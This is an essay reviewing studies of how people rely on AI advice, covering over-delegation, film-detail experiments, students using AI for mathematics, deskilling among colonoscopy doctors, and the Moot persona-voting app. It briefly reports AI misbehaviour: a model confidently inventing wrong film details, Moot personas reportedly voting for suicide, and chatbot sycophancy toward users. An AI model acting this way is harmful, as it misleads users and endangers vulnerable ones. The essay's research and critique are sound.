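Here *p*ₐ is the chance that the AI is right, *φ* is the chance that the check catches an error, and *V* is how much better success is than failure for the worker. A worker who catches an error still has to redo the task, at a cost of *C*_w, and succeeds with probability *p*_w. For example, a Wharton participant who realises that "20 cents" is wrong still has to find "10 cents". The last term, *C*ᵥ, is the cost of the check.

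A choice that is sensible for the worker can be bad for the employer. In the example that Huang and colleagues use for their graphs, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65%. A success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker, and 26 units more to the employer. Suppose the worker is poor at catching errors, and doing a task by hand takes 2 units of effort. If they hand it to the AI unchecked, they lose 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units from the lower success rate but save 2 units of effort, so they hand it over. The employer loses 0.10 × 26 = 2.6 units and gets back only 0.6 from the saved effort.

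A slightly better AI can make the results worse. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the worker would lose 2.1 units by handing over the task and save 2, so they would do it themselves and get 75% right. When the AI improves to 65%, they hand it over and the success rate falls to 65%. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation, because the worker has made no error of reasoning. Their mathematical model doesn't show how often real workers behave this way, but it does show that a low rate of checking isn't enough to prove that someone is reasoning badly.

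People can also follow AI too little. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on how people use chatbots to look things up, calls this underreliance and says it can be as harmful as overreliance, though researchers have studied it less. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found slightly more underreliance than overreliance in teams that answered questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them 1.7% of the time when they had started out right. But when one AI agreed with their own wrong answer, they failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time.

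### Six questions that the AI got wrong

An experimenter can't learn much from watching people follow good advice if following it is sensible. So Marcoccia and colleagues, who work at universities in Paris, Rome and Milan, looked for questions on which the AI would give bad advice without hidden instructions to do so. They chose questions about small visual details in films. People rarely write about these online, so a model trained mostly on text tends to make them up.

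One of the six questions asked for the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and another asked for Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. Others were more obscure, such as which vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Most participants had probably never seen that film, and for them "I don't know" was the right thing to say.

Participants in these experiments could leave any answer blank or say they didn't know, whereas Shaw and Nave's puzzles required a number. Two of the researchers read the answers and counted how often each person suspended judgment. They counted blanks, statements such as "I'm not sure", and random typing as suspended judgment, but treated a hedged guess such as "green?" as an answer.

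The five experiments involved 3,132 people recruited through Prolific. In Study 1a, 314 people answered the questions, and a randomly chosen group could send each question to Step 3.5 Flash, a model from StepFun. The AI failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so Study 1b repeated the experiment with 310 new people and used stored answers. For each question, the researchers took three answers the model had given in Study 1a and showed one at random to anyone who asked for advice.

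The later studies added financial stakes. Study 2 (812 people) randomly varied both access to AI and whether answers had stakes. With stakes, participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. They also rated their confidence after each question. Study 3 (843 people) dropped the ratings and reminded people of the stakes on every question. Study 4 (853 people) was the same as Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically.

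| | Suspended judgment, no AI | Suspended judgment, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

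Access to AI reduced suspended judgment to a few percent in every comparison. Without AI, the rate varied much more, from 44% in Study 1b to only 17% in the no-stakes condition of Study 2, even though both used the same six questions. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking people to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess. If so, a rating scale alone can discourage many people from saying "I don't know".

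In the no-stakes version of Study 3, wrong answers rose from 40.5% of the total without the AI to 87.8% with it, calculated from the published averages. About 30 points of that 47-point increase came from fewer "I don't know" responses, and the other 17 came from fewer right answers. Because people were randomly assigned to have the AI or not, its advice must have led some of them to get questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

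The low scores suggest that people copied nearly everything. Marcoccia and colleagues describe all 18 stored answers as incorrect, but by their own answer key the green turtle in one answer is acceptable, and the white uniform with dark blue trim in another may be too. Someone who copied every answer they were shown would therefore score 6% on average, or 11% if the uniform counts. Participants with AI and no stakes scored between 7% and 11%. People also make mistakes of their own, so these scores don't prove copying, but participants can have found few right answers independently.

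Confidence rose with AI while accuracy fell. In Study 2 without stakes, people without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 on average and got 28% right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People with AI rated theirs at 75.9 and got 10% right. With stakes, average confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. These increases are several times the 11.7-point increase in the first Wharton experiment, perhaps because people without AI had so little confidence on the film questions.

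Participants rated every question, including those they declined, which lowers the average for the group without AI. But this can't explain much of the difference. Even if that group had rated every declined question zero, their ratings for the rest would have averaged only about 36.

### What ten cents changed

With stakes, people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. Someone whose chance of being right is *p* can therefore expect to gain 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 cents from answering. That is positive only if *p* is above 50%, so anyone less sure than that should decline.

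In Study 3, people with AI got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, which under this rule works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents, and someone who wrote "I don't know" six times would have lost nothing.

For people with AI and stakes in Study 2, answering still made sense given how sure they felt. Their average confidence was well above 50, so they expected to make money, but that confidence was mistaken. People without AI arguably made their mistake in deciding to answer. Their average confidence was below 50, yet they answered 79% of the questions and lost money as a result.

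Financial stakes made people rely less on the AI. Requests for advice fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in Study 2, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. Accuracy with AI rose by 5 to 7 points in each of the three studies. Unlike the Wharton study, which combined pay with feedback, these studies gave no feedback after each question, so money can evidently improve accuracy modestly without it.

People using AI still rarely said "I don't know." In Study 2, the rate stayed at 1% or 2%. In Study 3, it rose from 2% to 8% with reminders on every question, but people with the same stakes and no AI said "I don't know" 41% of the time.

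Marcoccia and colleagues had preregistered a different prediction, that stakes would make people decline to answer more often and that AI would weaken this effect. In Study 3, stakes raised suspended judgment by 8.9 points without AI and 6.2 points with it, so the interaction (the difference between these two effects) was about −3 points. It was also about −3 points in Study 2 and about +1 in Study 4. All three interactions could easily be due to chance.

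The researchers conclude that AI and stakes acted largely independently. That conclusion may be too strong, because the estimates are rough. In Study 3, the true interaction could plausibly be anywhere from −11 to +5 points.

The conclusion also depends on measuring the effects in percentage points. Hardly anyone with AI declined to answer, so even a small increase was proportionally large. In Study 3, monetary stakes multiplied the odds of declining by about 1.5 without AI and by about 5 with it. Measured by odds, people with AI responded more strongly to the money, the opposite of the prediction.

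Press reports made the effect of the incentives harder to judge by mixing the studies. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that incentives raised willingness to admit ignorance from 3% to 8%, still far below a baseline of 44%. The 8% comes from Study 3, but the 3% and the 44% come from Study 1b, which had no stakes. In Study 3, the figures corresponding to 3% and 44% are 2% and 41%, so the article's overall impression is right.

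### Advice that nobody asked for

Study 4 is relevant to the objection by Ganapini and colleagues that people increasingly see AI answers without asking for them. Suspended judgment fell as much as it had in Study 3, from 35% to 1% without stakes and from 39% to 7% with them.

The effect of AI therefore doesn't depend on people choosing to ask for it. But Study 4 is a limited test of how unsolicited advice affects reluctant people. In Study 3 without stakes, participants had requested advice on 88% of the questions, so showing it automatically could change what they saw on only the remaining 12%. The Wharton participants, by contrast, opened their chatbot on only about half the puzzles. A task that people prefer to do themselves would better test how unrequested answers affect those who wouldn't have asked.

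Study 4 also helps explain why stakes improved accuracy. In the earlier studies, people with money at stake could avoid bad advice by not requesting it. In Study 4 they saw it regardless, and stakes still raised their accuracy from 7% to 14%, so they must have rejected more of the AI's answers. Some may have looked up the films online, but the researchers didn't record whether participants consulted other sources.

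### Was it unreasonable to believe the AI?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain why people stopped suspending judgment, because the advice was usually wrong. The tool was indeed unreliable, but whether it is reasonable to trust a source depends on the evidence available at the time. A passenger who follows directions from someone in a station uniform hasn't been careless if that person turns out to be an actor.

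The participants had little evidence that the AI was weak on these questions. They never saw its name, and its answers were fluent and specific. It had given different answers about what was on the bow of the pirates' ship in *Asterix and Obelix*: a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. Anyone who read all three would have had good reason to doubt it, but in the studies with stored answers, each person saw only one.

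Participants' experience with other chatbots would also have misled them, because the researchers deliberately used a weak model. On July 9, the researchers put the same questions to three stronger models. By the answer key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three. All three failed the question about Monica's vehicle, a Toyota Aygo. Someone who copied all of GPT-5.5's answers would have scored 83%, about three times what people scored alone, so a confidence of 76 would have been slightly too low.

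In Huang and colleagues' model, people who overestimate an AI delegate too much even though they reason correctly from what they believe. The film experiments fit that description. 克莉斯汀 (2026) wrote in *守住审慎判断底线 “AI幻觉”正干扰我们的判断力*, an article on a Chinese news site, that most people adopt AI answers even when they clearly know that AI makes mistakes. The participants' behavior would be much harder to defend if they had known how often this AI was wrong, but the researchers didn't measure what participants knew.

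A fall in "I don't know" answers isn't bad in itself, either. Someone who can't name the capital of Mongolia should stop saying "I don't know" after looking it up in an atlas. The experiments didn't compare AI with a search engine, a reference book or a human adviser, so they can't show whether AI makes people less likely to admit ignorance than other sources would.

The loss of right answers counts against the participants, since those who gave them up had some knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way from their own opinion toward an adviser's. The film participants seem to have moved almost all the way. Still, many of them probably remembered the film only vaguely, which is a poor reason to reject a source one believes to be reliable.

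Stakes also improved accuracy, although the advice stayed the same. The researchers take this to show that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their ability. Some participants could evidently have done better without stakes but didn't bother, which is close to what Shaw and Nave mean by surrender.

The rule for checking also predicts this. Checking wasn't worth the effort when a wrong answer about a film cost nothing, but some people checked when a wrong answer cost ten cents. Accepting an answer without checking it can therefore be both surrender by Shaw and Nave's definition and a reasonable use of time.

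A direct test would tell some participants how often the AI gets such questions right. If they knew it was right one time in ten and still gave its answers with a confidence of 76, the original participants' behaviour could not be defended as reasonable trust. If they went back to saying "I don't know", the original participants had mostly lacked information about the AI's accuracy. The second outcome seems more likely, because students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues became wary of a consistently wrong AI once they saw the correct answers.

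## Mathematics practice and medical screening: does reliance weaken skill?

Some commentators treat the Wharton study as proof that AI weakens people's thinking through disuse. When Downey interviewed the researchers for The Capitol Forum, he told them that people who hand over their judgment are "weakening" their ability to think for themselves.

Shaw and Nave did not test whether relying on AI weakens skill. Each participant took part in a single session, and nobody measured their reasoning before they first used a chatbot or weeks afterwards. Someone who copied the chatbot's wrong answer, "20 cents", may have been able to work out the right one, "10 cents", both then and the next day. Nave told The Capitol Forum that loss of skill was "a legitimate concern" and would probably come slowly. Shaw said it could begin when people get good results from AI on a task such as coding, come to trust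 it, and then start using it for questions on which it is less reliable.

Other researchers have found fairly good evidence that AI help can stop students from learning something new. The evidence that it makes experienced professionals lose existing skills is thin, and the studies disagree.

### Ten years of mathematics practice

In May 2026, Rismanchian and colleagues published a study based on ALEKS, an online mathematics program that more than four million students use each year. The publisher McGraw Hill owns ALEKS and employs four of the five authors, and the fifth has interned there.

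The records don't show which students used AI, so the researchers compared two kinds of problem. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and type its answer into ALEKS within seconds. Graph problems are harder to give to a chatbot, because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using AI to skip the work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

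Suppose students used to spend ten minutes on a word problem and eight on a graph problem. If both times fell by a tenth, the cause could be a faster website or more hurried students. If word problems dropped to seven minutes while graph problems stayed at eight, the cause must be something specific to word problems.

The researchers applied this comparison to 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025, using the model

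*log of time* = *topic* + *quarter* + *β* × *word problem* × *quarters since ChatGPT*

The first two terms account for some topics taking longer than others and for changes that affect every problem in a given three-month period. "Word problem" is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, so *β* is the extra change per quarter for word problems. Among college students, *β* was −0.0284, or about 2.8% less time each quarter, which adds up to about 27% over eleven quarters.

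| | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

Time spent on graph problems stayed stable at every age. The differences between age groups are consistent with AI being the cause, because older students do more of their work alone and can use a chatbot without asking anyone.

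The researchers also compared supervised and unsupervised students on a placement test that runs on ALEKS. More than 400 American colleges use the test to decide which mathematics course new students may take. Some students take it at home, and others take it under supervision in a testing center. Without supervision, time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. With supervision it didn't change, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 3%. If students had simply become quicker at word problems, they would have been quicker in the testing center too.

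The placement test also provided a measure of knowledge. Students usually take it once, practice on ALEKS, and then take it again. The program normally chooses questions based on how a student is doing, but about one in thirty is an extra question chosen at random. Rismanchian and colleagues used only these extra questions. Under supervision, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. A student who once had a 60% chance of being right would now have about a 53% chance. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85%, which would raise the same student's chance to about 74%.

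The researchers interpret this as cognitive surrender, not offloading. Unlike someone who uses a calculator for the arithmetic, a student who pastes the whole problem into an AI tool skips the practice that would have fixed the method in memory. They also say that calculators and search engines did not cause a similar loss of knowledge, but they give no figures. Choudhuri and colleagues, however, mention research suggesting that search engines made people less likely to remember information they expected to find online.

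"Surrender" fits the ALEKS records only loosely. A student who got stuck and asked a chatbot for a hint would also finish sooner, but that would be offloading. Another student might paste in a whole assignment just to get it done, knowing they had learned nothing. That wouldn't fit Nave's description of surrender either, in which people don't recognize that they have handed over the decision.

### What else could explain the results?

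The drop in study time is hard to explain without AI. Any other cause would have to speed up work on word problems but not graph problems, affect older students most, and disappear under supervision. The true drop may be larger than the published estimates. Before ChatGPT, college and high school students were gradually taking longer on word problems relative to graph problems, and allowing for that trend raises the estimates to 36% and 37%. Some students may also have given a chatbot pictures of graph problems, which would reduce the time spent on those too and hide part of the drop.

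The evidence on knowledge is much weaker. It comes from 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall in the odds runs from 2% to 44%. To check how easily chance could produce such a result, the researchers randomly relabeled which questions counted as word problems and reran the analysis, repeating this 1,000 times. A difference at least as large as the observed one appeared in 5.6% of these shuffles, or in 2.7% when they swapped labels only among questions of similar difficulty.

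Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI can explain why scores fell under supervision and rose without it. But the pattern could have two separate causes. Students' use of AI during the unsupervised test could have raised those scores, while something unrelated to AI lowered the supervised ones.

The pandemic is one possible explanation for the fall in supervised scores. Most students who entered college in 2024 and 2025 were in about seventh to ninth grade when schools closed, and many would normally have been learning algebra. If the closures hurt students' skill with word problems more than their skill with graph problems, supervised scores would have fallen in exactly these years. The researchers got similar results when they left out tests taken between early 2020 and mid-2021, but that doesn't rule out the pandemic, because the students whose schooling suffered took the test later.

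The researchers acknowledge that the study also can't show whether the students who rushed their word problems were the ones who later got them wrong, because the practice times and placement scores come from different sets of students.

### Experiments that took the AI away

A randomized experiment avoids most of these problems. Rismanchian and colleagues summarize one that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025. About 1,000 high school students practiced mathematics, some of them with unrestricted access to GPT-4. Compared with those without it, students with access did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI.

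This is stronger evidence of harm to learning than the ALEKS records, although the experiment lasted only one semester. It also shows why students may not notice the problem, since their work looks better while they have the AI.

Rismanchian and colleagues also describe three experiments by Grace Liu and colleagues (2026), in which AI help improved people's performance on mathematics and reading tasks. When people later worked without it, they did worse and were less persistent. Part of that drop may reflect lower motivation rather than lost ability, because someone who has just had instant answers may find working alone tedious and give up early.

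Other studies suggest that the result depends on what students use AI for. In an experiment that Choudhuri and colleagues cite, secondary school students who relied on AI-generated notes found a reading task easier but remembered less than classmates who wrote their own. In an earlier study by Choudhuri and other researchers, AI helped software engineering students when they had already tried a problem and wanted to clear up a concept or get unstuck. Students who turned to it before they understood the basics ran into trouble.

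### What students say about their own habits

Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students in spring 2025 to try to measure AI's longer-term effects on habits of thought. A student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to rate themselves 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection than a student with average use, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on wanting to know why something works. The pattern was much the same for beginning and advanced students.

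The researchers suggest that students may be caught in a "cognitive debt cycle", in which relying on AI weakens their habits of thought and weaker habits make them rely on it more. A single survey can't show such a cycle. Researchers would have to follow the same students over several terms to see which changed first, their use of AI or their habits. The researchers write of "effects" throughout the paper, but in the limitations section they say that they report associations, not causes. The tables also contain at least one slip, a confidence interval that doesn't include its own estimate.

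Students' reports about themselves may also be unreliable. Rismanchian and colleagues mention an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who had clearly used AI denied it. Even honest answers describe habits rather than ability, since a student who seldom reflects on coursework might do so well when an exam requires it.

### Doctors working without the AI

Students who rely on AI may never learn a skill, while doctors who start using it late in their careers could lose one they already have. Most of the research on whether this happens to doctors concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyze the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they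 find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience. The centers then used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

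The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The doctors found advanced adenomas at the same rate as before, about 0.06 per examination, but these growths are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a change.

AI was used on randomly scheduled days, but patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the system arrived. The later patients had a median age of 59 instead of 62, so they would be expected to have fewer adenomas, but they also included more men, who tend to have more. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period.

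The researchers could not adjust for everything. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The real increase was probably larger, because the researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each center after the AI arrived. Tired or hurried doctors might well find fewer growths.

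Venet Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter to the journal, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when they had AI, and infer that doctors wait for the AI's box to appear. A doctor with this habit would find less without AI, but might recover quickly after a reminder to search the whole screen.

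van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favorable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths may spend less effort on that and more on exposing every part of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. This is possible, but the Polish results offer no sign that the doctors got better at anything else. In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

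A later study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

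| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they lost it, their results were not clearly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. For them, the data rule out a fall as large as the Polish one, but not a fall of 4 or 5 points.

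Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Polish study, note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors might lose the habit of waiting for the AI's box once the AI is gone for good. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no benefit from the AI, which suggests that they never relied on it enough to lose much skill. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 millimeters, so it would have missed any decline in detecting them.

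The less experienced Norwegian doctors did their final examinations an average of about 17 months after those in the first phase. They should have improved with practice over that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline over three years at a single center in Japan. The center had AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors, like the Polish ones, examined some patients with AI and others without it. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived got even better at finding them without it, and the rest stayed about the same. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of doctors at 53, many more than in the other studies. But three years of practice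 could have masked a loss of skill here too.

One study even found a gain. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have taken about a minute longer, perhaps because the frequent alerts had taught them to look more carefully.

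This result is less certain than the 6,000 patients suggest, because the study compared three doctors with three others. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. With differences that large, one unusually good doctor in the AI group could account for the whole gap.

The evidence that doctors lose skill when they rely on AI still comes mainly from Budzyń's study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence of deskilling and found only that study.

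### Which skills can people afford to lose?

Even a real loss of skill might not matter. Nave told The Capitol Forum that people no longer wash their clothes by hand or find their way around without help. Van de Sande and colleagues make the same point, using calculators and autopilot as examples.

People lose little by giving up washing clothes by hand, because washing machines are nearly always available and even someone who has never hand-washed a shirt can see when it comes out dirty. Autopilot is less reassuring, because pilots have to take over when it fails. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and co-authors cite research suggesting that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. Doctors may also have to work without AI. In the Science Media Centre reactions, Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire gives the example of a cyberattack that suddenly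 leaves a hospital without it.

Whether a skill is safe to give up depends largely on whether people can recognize a bad result without it. Most people no longer need long multiplication, but they do need a sense of how large the answer should be. If a typing mistake makes a calculator show 1,616 for 1,347 times 12, anyone who sees that the answer must be more than 13,470 will reject it. Someone who has forgotten their algebra can still catch the chatbot's mistake about the mug and the spoon by adding the two prices.

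Doctors need two skills to catch an AI's mistakes during a colonoscopy. If the AI draws a box around healthy tissue, the doctor has to be able to tell it from a growth. If the AI misses a growth, no box appears, and only a doctor who is still searching the screen will find it. The AI makes this searching skill less necessary, but the doctor still needs to practice it. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry especially about sessile serrated lesions, growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas and take more effort to spot.

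Programmers face a similar problem when AI writes their code. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes a team of students who built software quickly until, in the eighth week, simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. Nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together. Storey traces this kind of problem to cognitive surrender and argues that a team can safely let AI write code only if its members, between them, still understand what the program is for and how it works. One warning sign is a change that has an unexpected result, which programmers can notice only if they predict what the change will do before they run it. Storey draws on teaching and earlier research, and doesn't measure whether programmers lose skill.

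People also need to know when to doubt an AI's answers. Shaw gives the example of someone whose trust in AI spreads from coding to other subjects, which can happen without any loss of reasoning ability. That person may be able to check an answer but see no reason to, because they don't know that the AI is less reliable on the new subject. The participants in the film-question experiments were in much the same position.

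People mostly gain these checking skills by doing the work themselves. An adult who learned algebra at school and now leaves it to a chatbot can probably still set up a word problem and notice a wrong answer. A student who has pasted every word problem into a chatbot since the age of 14 may never have learned to do either. The findings on students are therefore more worrying than those on doctors, even if every doctor in the Polish study did get worse.

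## Moot and the use of chatbots for personal decisions

Moot is a phone app in which five AI personas debate a user's question, such as whether to take a new job, and then vote on it. The personas are called The General, The Sage, The Skeptic, The Diplomat and The Architect. The app recommends the majority view. Its maker, Studio 42, promises "decisions you can trust" on the App Store. The Next Web noted that nobody has independently evaluated such claims by the company.

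Studio 42 doesn't name the AI model behind the personas. Users need a paid plan to start a debate. In March 2026, according to the App Store's *Moot* listing, the Moot Pro plan cost $9.99 a month or $39.99 a year, and extra advisers such as The Stoic and The Maverick cost $2.99 each. The seller is Thoughty2 Ltd.

Moot came out in December 2025, according to AppGoblin's *Moot* page, though The Next Web wrote that it launched in 2026. AppGoblin, an outside service, estimated that Moot had about 12,300 installations and 1,900 monthly users on Apple devices in April 2026. Its Android estimates, from a few weeks earlier, were 1,600 installations and 200 monthly users. The App Store still offered Moot in June, but it is unclear whether the app is still running.

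### A decision without an answer key

In June 2026, The Next Web linked Moot to the Wharton study by presenting Moot as a commercial product built on the impulse that Shaw and Nave had named. The link is only thematic, since no participant in the study used Moot or asked a chatbot about their own life.

The same article retold two cases from Business Insider. Carolyn Yoo, a former software engineer in New York, consulted the chatbot Claude about quitting her job and telling her parents, and about a friend who had upset her. Dominic Frisby, a financial writer, asked a chatbot for relationship advice and found the answer more useful than anything a friend had offered. Neither case is clearly cognitive surrender. Someone who talks through a resignation with a chatbot may think about it harder than they would have alone.

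Participants followed wrong answers 80% of the time, but that figure can't be applied to personal decisions because measuring it requires knowing which answers are wrong. Shaw and Nave could plant "20 cents" as a wrong answer because algebra shows that the correct answer is 10 cents. Researchers can't show in the same way that an answer to "Should I leave my job?" is wrong, so they can't count how often people accept wrong answers to it.

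Parts of a personal decision can still be checked. Suppose a new job pays $10,000 a year more but adds 45 minutes to the commute each way. Over 220 working days, that is 330 extra hours, so the raise comes to about $30 before tax for each extra hour of travel. If a chatbot calculates $60, anyone can catch the mistake. But whether an evening hour at home is worth more than $30 depends on the person, so a chatbot's answer to that question can't be right or wrong in the same way as its arithmetic.

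Researchers can measure a chatbot's influence without knowing the right answer if they record what people think before they use it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), 240 people made investment decisions that had several defensible answers. They saw a case for and against investing in each company, and talked to an AI that argued for one of six possible rankings. The researchers could compare each person's first ranking with the AI's and see whether the person moved toward the AI's ranking. A similar experiment on career advice could show how far a chatbot moves people, though not whether they are better off afterwards.

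### Are five advisers better than one?

Studio 42 compares using Moot to asking five mentors for help. There is sound mathematics behind asking several people, at least for questions with a right answer. Suppose five advisers each choose correctly between two options 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.08 ≈ 0.68

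The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three and four advisers out of five. The panel is right about 68% of the time, 8 percentage points more often than any one member. If the five always agree, however, the panel is right only 60% of the time, because the other four add nothing. On questions where each independent adviser is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than a single adviser and is right 32% of the time.

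Five personas played by one model are probably closer to the panel that always agrees. They are based on the same training data, so they are likely to share its gaps. Their answers also depend on the same account of the problem, written by the user, whereas five friends might include one who knows the user's boss or remembers how the last sudden resignation turned out.

Five votes look like more evidence than they are. If five independent advisers with 60% accuracy all agreed, their answer would have about an 88% chance of being right. Five copies of one adviser would always agree, but they would be right only 60% of the time.

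Moot may have the opposite problem. One reviewer on the App Store complained that the personas always voted 3 to 2. Independent advisers who are each right 60% of the time would split that way in about 58% of votes, so ten such splits in a row would happen only about once in 250 tries. If the reviewer is right, the model may be producing close votes because its instructions call for disagreement. A 3–2 vote is weak evidence even from independent advisers, because two votes on each side cancel out and the majority is no more likely to be right than a single adviser, at 60%.

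Another reviewer wrote that the personas regularly voted against the side they had argued for. Studio 42 acknowledged a "voting inconsistency issue" and said it was working on it. The reviewer who noticed the 3–2 splits made a more serious complaint, that the personas had voted for suicide when users asked whether to kill themselves or make coffee. Studio 42 replied that it was working to prevent misuse. These are unverified complaints from individual users, but the last one illustrates a risk of putting every question to a vote instead of stopping to ask what is wrong, as a human adviser would.

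An app could make its advisers more independent by using different models. According to its App Store listing, *Delib.io Multi-AI Deliberation* puts each question to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok, Llama and Gemini and combines their answers into one verdict. Different models can still make the same mistakes. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to three models from different companies, all three got the one about Monica's vehicle wrong.

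Personas on one model can easily be instructed to disagree, but that doesn't make their mistakes independent. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), researchers gave models 500 detailed identities, looked for pairs that reached different verdicts on the same moral dilemma, and had them debate it.

A post on the Oxford Uehiro practical ethics blog describes a system closer to Moot. Several personas, such as a disability-rights advocate and a utilitarian, debate a hard medical decision as a committee and then vote. Replacing two of the personas changed the arguments but not the final choice. The choice may have been a good one from many points of view, or the underlying model may tend to produce it whatever personas it is given.

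The post's author wants the system to clarify deliberation, which is also the best argument for Moot. Someone eager to resign may not have thought about health insurance until The Skeptic brings it up. That objection is useful even if The Skeptic loses the vote 4 to 1, and would be just as useful if all five personas came from one model. *What Makes an Initial Reaction Ready for Discussion?* (2026), a student project that tested a writing tool with several AI personas, reached a similar conclusion from a small pilot. The personas helped when they raised a blind spot, a question or a challenge, but separate replies from each persona gave users more work.

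The vote adds less. A question about a job or a relationship has no right answer, so it is hard to say what "right 60% of the time" would mean, and the calculation above may not apply. In that case, the vote mostly reflects which characters the company put on the panel. Replacing one adviser with The Maverick could reverse a 3–2 result without any new fact about the job. A user who skips to the result also misses the objections, the part most likely to help.

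### When the chatbot agrees with the user

A chatbot can also do harm by adopting the user's opinion. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. It is almost the reverse of cognitive surrender. In the Wharton experiments, the chatbot's answer was fixed before anyone opened the chat window, but people who ask about their own lives often reveal what they hope to hear. A person who follows the reply may then be acting on their own first impulse, with more confidence than before.

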